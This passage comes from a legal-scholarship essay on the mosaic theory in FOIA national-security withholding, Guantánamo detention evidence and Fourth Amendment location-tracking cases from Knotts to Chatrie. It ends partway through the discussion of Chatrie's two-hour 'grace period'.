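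An agency may also be right about a danger it cannot prove, and Tatel's standard would then expose a real secret. Nobody knows how often that would happen, because no one keeps a count of the disclosures that have caused harm when combined with other facts.

### Do judges check the government's explanations?

Pozen and Schulhofer worked from individual cases, so it is unclear how typical those cases are. In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) tried to measure how closely judges check Exemption 1 claims, whether or not they involve a mosaic. For the period since the current executive order of December 2009, she examined every relevant decision she found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it, which gave her 106 entries. Some cases appear more than once because she logged separate sets of withheld records and successive rulings individually.

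She scored the government's written explanation in each entry from 0 to 3. A 0 meant boilerplate, such as a bare statement that a document contained intelligence sources and methods. A 3 meant the agency had described a concrete harm and explained how the release would cause it. She scored the explanations without looking at the outcome and gave the government the benefit of the doubt. Ten Yale students who scored a random selection gave the same scores on average.

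| Quality of explanation | Entries | Government won | Court put off a decision | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 26 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| 2 | 18 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 85% | 10% | 5% |

The government won about three-quarters of the time even when its explanation was clearly inadequate. Perlin found no statistically significant link between the quality of an explanation and the result, with or without controls for the level of classification, the judges' party background and whether the judges had read the documents. She concludes that most courts rubber-stamp the claims.

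The numbers are too small to show that quality makes no difference. The government did nine percentage points better with its best explanations than with its worst, but with only 21 and 41 entries in those two groups, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 30 points, or there could be none. The study also cannot show that the courts reached the wrong results, since a badly explained secret may still be a secret. Perlin acknowledges this, and her complaint is about the process. A judge who receives a boilerplate explanation can ask for a better one, but courts did so, or otherwise postponed a decision, in only three of the 21 entries with such explanations.

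Perlin describes an older case in which closer review led to the release of withheld records. In 1981 *The Washington Post* asked for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the Defense Department withheld many of them. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed expert read a sample of the 2,000 disputed documents and questioned some of the decisions to withhold them. The department then released numerous papers, including the text of an Associated Press news report, which it had not identified as a news report in its submissions to the court.

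Perlin also notes that Reagan-era language about harm "in the context of other information" no longer appears in the executive order, although courts still cite the mosaic theory when they defer under Exemption 1. She proposes that agencies report a probability with their claims. This would be an estimate of *p*, the term used earlier for the chance that a release completes a damaging picture. Officials would have to consider whether that chance is closer to 2% or 60%, and judges could ask for the basis of the estimate. Judges could rarely check the estimate itself, because the harm from a disclosure is so hard to observe.

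Courts insist on detail when an agency makes factual claims about its own files. *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), as summarised by Justia, concerned a request for FBI records on how the bureau thought about the mosaic theory and used it in handling FOIA cases. The FBI had first listed certain files as relevant, then said that they were unrelated to the request or that it had destroyed them. The D.C. Circuit, the most experienced FOIA court, found that the FBI had not explained how it knew either of these things, set aside part of the judgment in the FBI's favour and sent the case back. The ruling concerned the adequacy of the FBI's account of its search and put no new limit on mosaic claims.

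### A law that does not ask who is asking

FOIA requesters do not have to show a personal stake in the records, as Schulhofer notes, or explain why they want them. The National Security Archive, a group that collects declassified documents, says the guiding principle is that a release to one requester is treated as a release to the whole public. This is why the judges in the detainee case discussed what al-Qaeda would do with a list that civil liberties groups had requested.

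Simmons argues in *Leaving the FOIA Window Open* that artificial intelligence makes this "blind requester" principle more dangerous. Congress designed FOIA for paper, but agencies now release data in bulk, and Simmons warns that sophisticated requesters can use large requests and strategic lawsuits to rebuild databases that law enforcement agencies keep confidential. Seldon reports in *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* that each request could add to what earlier ones had produced. Simmons is a statistician at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which has an obvious interest in releasing less about its operations, but the technical point does not depend on that interest.

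Asking requesters about their motives would do little to stop this. A person who wants to hide a purpose can lie about it or send a friend, and once a record is public, it doesn't matter who received it first. Such questions would also burden journalists and other honest requesters. An agency would do better to compare each new release with everything it has already disclosed to anyone, just as a single privacy budget has to cover all questioners. Simmons recommends that agencies account for aggregation, adopt existing federal methods of data protection and use AI to look for risky combinations before releasing anything.

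Such a tool could make Pozen's problem worse. Software that searches thousands of documents for suspicious combinations will nearly always find some, so an agency could attach a mosaic claim to every refusal. But the same software could also help test a claim. An official could run it on the public records with and without the disputed document, and check whether it can work out the protected fact only when the document is included. If so, the agency has evidence to show a judge. If not, an adversary with private information might still be able to work out the fact, but the agency would have to explain what that information might be.

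### Mosaics as evidence at Guantánamo

In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in federal court. The government generally tried to show that a prisoner had more likely than not been part of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force. Much of its evidence consisted of intelligence reports, often of what other prisoners had told interrogators. It asked judges to view this evidence as a mosaic.

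Judge Kessler, who had ordered the release of the detainees' names seven years earlier, decided *Ahmed v. Obama* in 2009. Pakistani police had arrested Alla Ali Bin Ali Ahmed, a Yemeni, at a guesthouse in Faisalabad in 2002. The government said that he had trained and fought in Afghanistan, and relied largely on statements by fellow prisoners. Kessler accepted that intelligence analysts properly work by assembling fragments, but reasoned that a court has to decide whether facts have been proved, and that for this purpose a mosaic is only as good as the pieces of evidence in it and the links between them. She examined the allegations one by one, found the main witnesses unreliable and ordered the government to arrange Ahmed's release.

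Three months later she ruled for another Yemeni, Mohammed Al-Adahi, but this time the D.C. Circuit reversed her, in *Al-Adahi v. Obama* (2010). Al-Adahi had travelled to Afghanistan in the summer of 2001 with his sister, who was married to an associate of Osama bin Laden. He met bin Laden twice, stayed at an al-Qaeda guesthouse and spent about a week at a training camp, which expelled him for breaking its rules. Judge Randolph wrote that Kessler had made a basic mistake about probability by asking whether each fact proved membership by itself and then disregarding it if it did not.

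A short calculation shows what each judge was worried about. Suppose that before hearing any evidence, a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a man belonged to a group, or odds of 1 to 9. A witness then says he saw the man at a camp. The witness is three times as likely to say this if the man was a member as if he was not, so the odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second witness, unconnected to the first, gives equally strong evidence, the odds triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. A third such witness raises them to 27 to 9, or 75%.

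| Reports | Separate sources | All repeating one source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 25% |
| Three | 75% | 25% |

With three separate witnesses, membership is clearly more likely than not, although no witness alone brings the chance above 25%. A judge who makes the error Randolph described rejects each report because it falls short of 50%, and so stays at the initial 10%.

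If the three reports all go back to one prisoner's story, however, the later two add nothing, and the chance stays at 25%. A judge who counts them separately will wrongly reach 75%. Kessler's method guards against this because someone has to check where each report came from. A report also adds nothing if the prisoner would have told the same story about anyone, because it is then equally likely whether the man he accused is innocent or guilty.

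Kessler's point about tiles and Randolph's point about probability are therefore compatible. A judge should discard a report from a worthless source, or one that merely repeats another, and should keep one that is reliable but inconclusive. The two courts disagreed in part about whether Kessler had discarded reliable but inconclusive evidence.

Facts can also overlap when nobody has copied anyone. Bin Laden hosted a celebration of the marriage of Al-Adahi's sister, so a brother who had come only for her sake would probably have met him there. Once a judge knows about the marriage, the meeting adds much less to the case against Al-Adahi than it would against a stranger. The marriage does not, however, explain his time at the training camp. Randolph also reasoned that recruits used the guesthouse on their way to the camp, so Al-Adahi's stay there made it more likely that he was a recruit. The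 stay and the camp are more likely to occur together if he was a recruit than if he was a visiting relative.

A judge can work through these questions in a detention case because the government has to show each piece of its evidence, at least to the court and the prisoner's lawyers. The prisoner's side can attack a witness, trace two reports to one source or offer an innocent explanation that covers several facts at once. The groups that wanted the detainees' names could not challenge the government's evidence in any of these ways.

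## Location tracking is judged as a whole (2010–2018)

In August 2010, a few weeks after *Al-Adahi*, three other D.C. Circuit judges also judged the facts as a whole, this time in favour of a drug suspect. They considered four weeks of his car journeys together and held that the police had conducted a search by recording them all, even though every journey was on public roads.

Until then, courts had used what Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls the sequential approach. They asked whether each police step was a search on its own, and if none was, the Fourth Amendment did not apply. For example, when an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court judges the moving and the writing separately.

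### A drum of chloroform

Around 1980, courts could easily judge tracking one step at a time, because the technology could do so little. *United States v. Knotts*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983, is an example. Officers in Minnesota suspected a man of buying chemicals for a drug laboratory. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform before he bought it. They followed the drum by car towards Wisconsin, but gave up the chase when the driver tried to shake them off, and lost the signal. About an hour later they picked it up again from a helicopter, at a cabin belonging to a man named Knotts. After watching the cabin on and off for three days, they got a warrant and found the laboratory.

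Justice Rehnquist held that following the beeper was not a search. The driver had "voluntarily conveyed" his route, his stops and his destination to anyone who wanted to look, and police following him by car could have seen everything the beeper revealed. Knotts warned that this reasoning would let the police watch any citizen around the clock without a judge knowing. Rehnquist answered that if such "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever arose, the Court could decide then whether different principles applied.

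### Twenty-eight days of GPS data

Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, and Lawrence Maynard managed it. A task force suspected them of running a cocaine ring and got a warrant to put a GPS device on the Jeep that Jones drove. The warrant required the agents to install the device in Washington within ten days. They installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so the government later had to argue that it hadn't needed a warrant.

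According to Kerr, the device reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds while it was moving. In 28 days it produced more than 2,000 pages of data. The data helped link Jones to a house where agents found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. A jury convicted him and he received a life sentence.

In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Maynard* (2010), Judge Douglas Ginsburg overturned Jones's conviction. The government argued that *Knotts* had left open only the mass surveillance of many people. Ginsburg found that the brief Rehnquist was answering in *Knotts* had described the surveillance of one person for any length of time. He concluded that *Knotts* had decided only the case of a single journey of about 100 miles, not a month of tracking.

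He then gave two reasons why Jones had not exposed his movements to the public.

The first is that nobody would have seen all of Jones's journeys. The government pointed out that officers could lawfully have followed him everywhere. Ginsburg replied that the test is what people expect others to actually do. He relied on a case about a bus passenger's bag. A passenger expects strangers to push his bag aside, but not to feel it for drugs. Likewise, a driver expects passers-by to notice him, but the chance that a stranger would observe a whole month of his journeys is "essentially nil".

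This argument distinguishes a month of tracking from a single trip, but it would also cover much shorter tracking. If a particular stranger has a one in ten chance of seeing any given trip, independently of the others, his chance of seeing all of three trips is one in a thousand, so tracking someone for a single busy day might already be a search. The argument also depends on asking whether one stranger would see every trip. If sightings by different strangers count together, nearly every trip was probably seen by someone.

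Ginsburg's second reason is that a person's movements taken together reveal things that no single trip does. Repeated visits to a bar or a church show a habit, and an unexpected absence can show even more. A visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. The prosecution had in effect conceded the point at trial, when it told the jury to look for the pattern in Jones's movements, "over and over again".

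That is the better argument, because it identifies what the police gained by tracking Jones for so long. But it makes the answer depend on what the data happen to show. Police may learn more from an afternoon that reveals a suspect's serious illness than from a month of tracking someone who drives only to work.

Ginsburg relied on the secrecy cases. He took from the FBI rap-sheet case the principle that people can have a privacy interest in a compilation of public facts, and he quoted the passage in *Sims* about facts that look trivial to the uninformed. He adopted the claim about how facts combine, but not the deference that usually goes with it. The rap-sheet case is the closer precedent because it is about privacy, but it interprets FOIA. Justice Stevens had warned in a footnote that what privacy means in that statute is a different question from what the Constitution protects.

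The government also objected that the ruling's reasoning would forbid officers to tail a suspect for a long time. Ginsburg replied that the government had not named one real investigation that would be affected. Watching someone continuously for a week takes several officers, while another day of GPS tracking costs almost nothing. He did not decide the hypothetical case of a month-long tail.

### Adding up zeros

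Kerr named the new doctrine on the day of the ruling in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*, which called the decision "potentially revolutionary". The government asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court declined. Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) dissented, joined by three colleagues, including the future Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh. Sentelle thought that *Knotts* settled the matter and that the ruling conflicted with those of every other federal circuit that had considered the question.

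Sentelle objected to the idea that Jones had no expectation of privacy in any single fact the device recorded, yet "somehow acquired one" in the total (text reproduced by FindLaw). He reasoned that if the privacy interest in each movement is zero, the sum for any number of movements is also zero. Arvin Quist had made the same argument against classifying compilations, and it has the same weakness here.

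Sentelle had written the 2003 opinion that let the government withhold the September 11 detainees' names because a complete list might reveal too much. Judge Tatel, who had dissented from it, now joined Ginsburg's opinion. Neither judge necessarily contradicted himself. In 2003 Tatel had objected to the government's thin evidence, not to the idea that facts can reveal more together. Sentelle could accept that a month of journeys reveals a great deal and still think that the Constitution doesn't protect that information. But he would then need a reason for the law to recognise the combined effect when a terrorist assembles the facts and ignore it when the police do, since the facts combine in the same way in both cases.

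### A trespass and two concurrences

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. Justice Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on property rights rather than the mosaic theory. A car is one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects, and the government had "physically occupied private property" to obtain information. In his view, the *Katz* test of reasonable expectations had added to the older protection of property without replacing it. He distinguished *Knotts* because the officers in that case had put the beeper in the drum with the owner's consent, before the suspects bought it.

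This reasoning fits the sequential approach because attaching the device is a single act. The Court did not need to consider how long the tracking lasted, and an hour of tracking with an attached device would also be a search.

Justice Alito, joined by three others, agreed with the result but thought Scalia had disregarded the long, detailed tracking that mattered and focused on a small device that did the Jeep no harm. Under Scalia's reasoning, police conduct a search if they attach a device to a car for one short trip, but not if they follow it for far longer with unmarked cars and aircraft. If the government persuaded manufacturers to build a tracker into every car, there would be no physical intrusion.

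Alito based his own test on how expensive long surveillance used to be. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. People therefore expect that the police might track them briefly on public roads, but not that they would record every movement for a month. This reasoning applies the idea of practical obscurity to movements instead of records. Alito did not say when tracking becomes a search, only that "the line was surely crossed before the 4-week mark". He added that police who were unsure could get a warrant, and suggested that longer tracking might be acceptable for "extraordinary offenses".

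Scalia objected to almost all of this. He wrote that no earlier case had made the existence of a search depend on the crime under investigation, and that Alito had not explained why four weeks was surely too long or why a large cocaine conspiracy was not extraordinary. He also asked whether it would be a search to track a suspected seller of stolen electronics for two days, or a suspected terrorist for six months.

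Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion, but she also agreed with Alito that long-term GPS monitoring is a search in most investigations even without a trespass, which made five votes for that conclusion. She would have gone further than Alito, because even short monitoring can reveal trips to a psychiatrist, a union meeting or a mosque. She asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their politics, beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". She also doubted the third-party doctrine, because people now give companies so much information during ordinary tasks.

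The concurrences did not bind lower courts, but Kerr reports that the FBI's general counsel told law students the opinions had caused turmoil in the bureau. Prosecutors prepared to retry Jones using four months of location records from his mobile-phone company. No officer had touched his phone to get them, so Scalia's reasoning would not help him.

### Kerr's questions

Kerr argued that courts should reject the theory before it spread. He accepted its aim of restoring the balance between privacy and police power after technology has upset it. But he objected that judging surveillance as a whole requires courts to answer many questions that do not arise under the sequential approach.

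Judges would first have to choose a standard, and the opinions offered three. Ginsburg asked what a stranger might observe, Alito asked what the public expects of the police, and Sotomayor asked how easily the government could learn private details. A weakness of Alito's test is that most people know little about police methods except from television, so a popular detective drama could reduce everyone's constitutional rights by leading viewers to expect more surveillance.

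Courts would then have to decide which acts to group. Kerr's examples show that even if the Supreme Court ruled that seven days of tracking is a search, much would still depend on how courts counted.

| What the police do | If courts count broadly | If courts count narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Run a GPS device for one hour a day over 28 days | 28 days: a search | 28 hours: no search |
| Track a suspect for five days, drop the case, and track him for three more days a few years later | 8 days: a search | 5 days and 3 days: no search |
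| State officers track him for five days, then federal officers for another five | 10 days: a search | 5 days each: no search |
| Use GPS for six days, phone records for three and officers on foot for one | 10 days: a search | 6 days of GPS: no search |

Under the narrow method, police could stay below the threshold by splitting up their surveillance. Two agencies could divide a ten-day operation between them, or one agency could change tools on the sixth day. The broad method prevents this, but it may retroactively turn ordinary police work into a search. The federal officers in the third example, for instance, may not know that the state investigation took place.

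It is also unclear when the search begins. The government might collect a month of data and never combine it, or the police might only analyze data that a company collected. Fourth Amendment law has traditionally regulated how officials acquire information, not what they do with it afterwards. Alito and Sotomayor, however, wrote about cataloguing and aggregating information, which happen after it is acquired.

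If an aggregate is a search, officers also need to know what authority to obtain. A warrant must describe a particular place, and a month of driving covers many places. This problem looks manageable, though Kerr treats it as a serious obstacle. The warrant for Jones authorised a tracking device on one Jeep, and later warrants could name a vehicle or a phone and set a number of days. It is harder to say what officers must have probable cause to believe. In 2011 a magistrate refused to let investigators track a fugitive's phone because his location, though useful for arresting him, was not evidence of a crime.

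The last group of questions is about remedies. If seven days is the limit and the police track a man for ten, a court could exclude all the data or only the last three days. If they saw him commit a crime on the second day, that observation was lawful when they made it, and they would have made it even if they had stopped after seven days. In a 2012 case, three heroin dealers shared three cars, which agents had tracked for two months, a few days and two days. A court applying the theory would have to decide whether all three men could object to the whole operation. Kerr also predicted that courts would often admit the evidence anyway, because officers can easily break an unclear rule in good faith.

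He thought the technology would be obsolete before judges answered these questions. He argued that they should instead choose between two clear rules, as the Court did in *Katz*, which did not distinguish short wiretaps from long ones. Either GPS tracking is never a search and legislatures may restrict it, or it is always a search and *Knotts* must be overruled.

Kerr raises real questions, but each of his two rules has a drawback. If tracking is never a search, the police can follow everyone indefinitely unless a legislature forbids it. If it is always a search, they need a warrant to track a single drum of chloroform. The mosaic theory is attractive because many people would reject both results.

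### The replies

Some early defenders of the theory left the details to the courts. Priscilla Smith and her co-authors wrote that answering such puzzles "is why we have judges". Several privacy scholars argued in a joint Supreme Court brief in *Jones* that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere in search law. Kerr reasonably replied that being confident that answers exist is no substitute for giving them.

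Christopher Slobogin offered answers in a draft statute that set different requirements for different kinds and lengths of surveillance, with limits such as twenty minutes and 48 hours. Kerr replied that this was legislation, not constitutional interpretation, and that Congress can draw arbitrary lines more easily than judges can. But the Supreme Court sometimes sets numerical limits too. In 1991 it gave the police 48 hours, in ordinary cases, to bring someone arrested without a warrant before a magistrate. In 2010 it ruled that once a suspect who asked for a lawyer has been out of custody for 14 days, officers may try again to question him. That rule settles much the same question that Kerr raised with his example of tracking that stops and starts again.

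In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), David Gray and Danielle Citron agreed that people need protection from the sheer quantity of data officials can gather, but they proposed judging the technology instead of counting the days of tracking in each case. The Fourth Amendment would govern any use of a technology, even to track a short trip, if the technology would make broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible when officials could use it as they pleased. That would depend on how much the technology captures, how easily the police can expand its use and what it costs.

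Under this approach, none of the rows in the table matter, because an operation is no longer lawful just for being short. The approach also brings Gray and Citron surprisingly close to Kerr, since both would settle the matter once for each technology. Courts would still have to decide what counts as one technology. A single camera that reads number plates captures very little, but ten thousand connected cameras can follow a car across a country, so a court would have to decide how many cameras make a network.

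Kerr's warning that the theory would discourage legislation has weak support. He points out that Congress protected bank records by statute after the Court refused to, and that bills on location tracking stalled in the months after *Jones*, though he admits this evidence is sparse. Alito's opinion in *Jones* provides a counterexample, the comprehensive wiretapping law that Congress passed soon after the Court extended constitutional protection in *Katz*.

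### A threshold from machine learning

Alito was sure that four weeks of tracking was a search, but he did not explain how it differs from four hours of tracking. This remained an objection to any rule that counts days. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin and three co-authors looked for an answer in *When Enough is Enough*, which treats the mosaic theory's claim about combined data as something researchers can measure.

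The method gives a learning program more and more data about a person and measures how well it predicts a fact not included in the data. If accuracy jumps after a certain period, a judge has a reason to set the threshold there, but any threshold is arbitrary if accuracy rises at a steady rate.

The paper relied largely on existing experiments, including a 2012 study in which a program guessed facts about volunteers from their mobile-phone data. The program became much better at identifying a person's partner after five days of data. Its guesses about ethnicity hardly improved for five weeks, then improved sharply, and did so again after 28 weeks. The paper concluded that thresholds exist and that the length of an investigation should therefore matter in law.

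These results support Ginsburg's second argument, since they show that the whole can reveal something a smaller part did not. They are less useful for setting a time threshold. The jump comes after five days for one fact and five weeks for another, so a judge must first decide which facts deserve protection. It may also come sooner with better software or more detailed data, and the volunteers may not have been typical of suspects. A threshold based on what a program could infer in 2012 would need regular revision, which is the obsolescence problem Kerr had predicted.

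### Carpenter: 12,898 locations

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in a case that involved no trespass. After a series of robberies around Detroit, one of the arrested men gave investigators the phone numbers of possible accomplices, including Timothy Carpenter. Prosecutors got court orders for his location records under a statute that requires less than probable cause. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018), one carrier supplied 127 days of records and another supplied two, for a total of 12,898 locations, or about 100 a day. The locations were approximate because the records show only which cell tower a phone connected to.

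On 22 June 2018 the Court ruled for Carpenter by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (McCubbin 2018, *Summary*). The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", a phrase it repeated in 2026. Roberts never used the word "mosaic", but he considered the movements together.

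He drew on both concurrences in *Jones*, reasoning like Alito that society had not expected the police to follow someone so closely for so long, and stressing, as Sotomayor had, what the records reveal about family, politics and religion. He wrote that the records, like GPS data, were "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled" (quoted in Courthouse News). He thought they were worse in one respect, because phone companies keep records on every customer for years. Officers must choose a suspect before they use a GPS device, but with phone records they can reconstruct the past movements of a person nobody suspected at the time.

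The government relied on the third-party doctrine, since Carpenter's phone companies held the records. Roberts declined to extend the doctrine to these location records because a phone logs its position whenever it is switched on, without its owner choosing to, and most people can't reasonably do without one. The doctrine still covers bank records and dialled telephone numbers, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

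Roberts answered some of Kerr's questions. The search takes place when the government obtains the records, not when the company creates them or when an analyst combines them. The police generally need a warrant, except in an emergency. He held that obtaining seven days of records is a search, and said the Court did not need to decide whether some shorter period would fall outside the Fourth Amendment. In *Chatrie*, the Court later rejected the argument that a short period does. Roberts did not address how to count days across different agencies or methods.

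The number seven came from one of the court orders, which had asked the second carrier for a week of records. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, asked why the line was not ten days, or three, or one. He also asked how the government could have searched five days of records it never received, since the carrier had sent only two. These questions closely resemble Kerr's about counting. One possible answer to the second is that an officer needs to know before making a request whether it requires a warrant, and at that point he knows only how much he is asking for.

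The prosecution in *Jones* had relied on a pattern over weeks, but Carpenter's jury saw maps that placed his phone near four of the robberies. The invasion of privacy came from the whole file, but a request limited to the hours of the robberies would have served the prosecution almost as well. Roberts did not say whether that narrower request would have been a search.

Carpenter himself did not benefit from the ruling. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit upheld his convictions because the investigators had relied in good faith on the statute. Kerr had predicted that this would happen under an unclear rule.

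## The search for a threshold, and the Supreme Court's refusal (2018–2026)

*Carpenter* left open whether obtaining less than seven days of phone location records is a search, and it left most other technologies for later cases. Over the next eight years, judges tried to work out how much tracking amounts to a search. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining any amount of phone location records is a search. Judges are still looking for a threshold for licence-plate cameras, which record a car only as it drives past.

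### Three hours, two days, three days

The first answers came in cases about phone location data, and *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a 2021 survey in the *Texas Law Review*, compares them. In *Sims v. State*, a Texas court held that police did not conduct a search when they tracked a phone in real time for less than three hours. *People v. Edwards* and *People v. Simpson* concerned stored records. The *Edwards* court held that obtaining two days of records was not a search, comparing a short run of records to "a single snapshot" of someone in the street. The *Simpson* court held that obtaining three days of records was a search, reasoning that the difference between three days and seven was trivial.

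The reasoning in *Simpson* has no natural stopping point. If three days is close enough to seven, then two is close enough to three, and a court could continue down to an hour. But two days of records is more than a snapshot, since it would contain about 200 locations at the rate Carpenter's phone companies logged his position.

The survey argues that courts were applying two versions of the mosaic theory. In one, a judge asks only what the data in the case revealed. In the other, a judge first asks whether that type of data could expose a person's private life if the police collected enough of it, and then whether they did. In *State v. Muhammad*, a Washington court considered what the type of data could expose but refused to ask whether the police had collected enough of it, because deciding case by case would create "practical problems". The Supreme Court later took much the same position.

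### Bridges, planes and poles

Other forms of tracking were harder to compare with *Carpenter*. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), police suspected a man of dealing drugs on Cape Cod. They used licence-plate readers on the two bridges to the Cape, four in all according to Government Technology's *Massachusetts Supreme Court Backs Use of License Plate Cameras*. According to FindLaw's *Commonwealth v. Jason J. McCarthy*, the data showed how often he had crossed over three months, and a live alert led to his arrest.

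The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not a search, because four readers at two fixed points revealed little about where he went. But it accepted the mosaic theory and applied it to the camera network, writing that "with enough cameras in enough locations" the stored data would invade a reasonable expectation of privacy (quoted by Privacy SOS). Orin Kerr, the theory's main critic, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment* that he believed this was the first appellate decision on plate-reader databases.

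Police planes photographed 90% of Baltimore for about 12 hours a day in a six-month pilot program, according to Yu, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the challengers. People appeared only as "pixelated dots", according to *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021), and a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit had found no search partly for that reason. The full court reversed the panel by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021).

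The majority reasoned that police could work out who the dots were from the whole of their movements. This is a strong form of the mosaic theory, because no photograph identified anyone. A person whose dot leaves the same house each morning probably lives there. The planes did not fly at night, so each track broke off in the evening, but an analyst could often use people's habits to pick it up again the next day.

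The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Tuggle* (2021). Federal agents had used three cameras on utility poles to watch the outside of an Illinois man's house for about 18 months. The court held that this was not a search, noting that the Supreme Court had never required lower courts to apply the mosaic theory. It also thought that cameras fixed on one house recorded only part of the man's life, whereas Carpenter had carried his phone everywhere.

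A year later the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, considered the same question in *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022). Agents had recorded the front of a house in Massachusetts for eight months. The six judges split evenly on whether this was a search, so the court left the question undecided. All six agreed that the evidence was admissible, because the three who thought it was a search also found that the agents had acted in good faith.

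| Case | What the police obtained | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Sims* | Under three hours of live phone tracking | No |
| *Edwards* | Two days of phone records | No |
| *Simpson* | Three days of phone records | Yes |
| *McCarthy* | Three months of crossings at two bridges | No |
| *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle* | Daytime photographs of 90% of a city, for six months | Yes, 8–7 |
| *Moore-Bush* | Eight months of video of one house | Judges split 3–3 |
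| *Tuggle* | About 18 months of video of one house | No |

The number of places the police could see explains these results better than the length of the surveillance. No time limit alone would fit them, since three days was too long in one case and 18 months was acceptable in another. A phone goes nearly everywhere its owner goes, and the planes recorded almost everything outdoors, while the bridge readers and pole cameras each covered one or two spots.

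Even that does not explain the pole-camera cases as a group. *Massachusetts holds long term pole camera surveillance of one's home can violate REP and state constitution* quotes a ruling that lists three courts that found a search after six weeks, two months and three months of video, all shorter than the period in *Tuggle*. The judges disagreed about what a camera outside a home reveals, and a longer recording would not have resolved that disagreement.

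### How many courts accepted the theory

In *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, tried to count how many courts accepted judging searches in aggregate. He examined 139 opinions that applied *Carpenter* to reach a new conclusion about a search. In 71 of them the judges considered how much data the police had gathered, and none of the other 68 rejected doing so. After adding the few opinions that discussed the theory by name, he counted about 73 in favour and 3 against, two of which came from the same case.

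The figures make the theory look more settled than it was. A court counts as in favour if it considered the amount of data, even if it decided the amount was too small. Tokson also distinguishes a weak form of the theory, which considers how much data one kind of surveillance collected, from a strong form, which adds up everything the government knows about a person. Under the strong form, an official who already knows that John sees a podiatrist and eats pretzels might conduct a search by looking at his utility bills. Courts had widely accepted the weak form but not broadly adopted the strong one, and Tokson recommends that they continue this way.

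*The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson, 2021) covers all 857 judgments that applied *Carpenter* up to March 2021, of which 217 gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a search had occurred. Judges mentioned the amount of data in 116 decisions, more often than any other factor, and it was strongly correlated with the outcome. In *United States v. Trice*, for example, police hid a camera near a suspect's door and recorded four short clips in six hours. The Sixth Circuit found that this captured far less than the phone records in *Carpenter* and was not a search. The correlation does not prove that the amount of data decided these cases, since a judge who has already reached a conclusion can cite the amount as a reason.

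Of the 399 decisions that substantively applied *Carpenter* to a search, 144, or 36%, admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, and did not decide whether there had been a search. Most of the 144 involved phone records that the police had obtained without a warrant. These rulings left the defendants without a remedy and gave the police no guidance on where the threshold lay.

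### The robbery in Midlothian

The Supreme Court took up the question in a case about two hours of data. On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage suggested he had been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to say which phones were inside a given area at a given time. The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service recorded the positions of users who had turned it on.

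The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google gave the police anonymous data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
2. The officers chose nine of these, and Google showed where they had gone, inside and outside the circle, over two hours.
3. The officers chose three, and Google supplied the users' names and contact details.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential district right after it. He asked the trial court to exclude the data. The court found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, a Fourth Circuit panel held that two hours of data did not amount to a search. The full court, which had ruled against Baltimore's planes four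 years earlier, then split seven to seven.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Chatrie. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, including Justice Kavanaugh, who had joined Sentelle's dissent over *Maynard*, and Chief Justice Roberts. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

Kagan found the case stronger than *Carpenter*. The tower records had placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Google recorded a phone's position to within about 20 metres, roughly 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Users could also look up and edit their own histories. She therefore treated the records as something like a personal journal, which the third-party doctrine did not open to the police.

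### Why two hours was a search

The government mostly argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person, because one visit to a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. It asked the Court to exempt some number of hours from the Fourth Amendment. Kagan called this a "grace period" and, in part C of her analysis, gave several reasons for refusing it.

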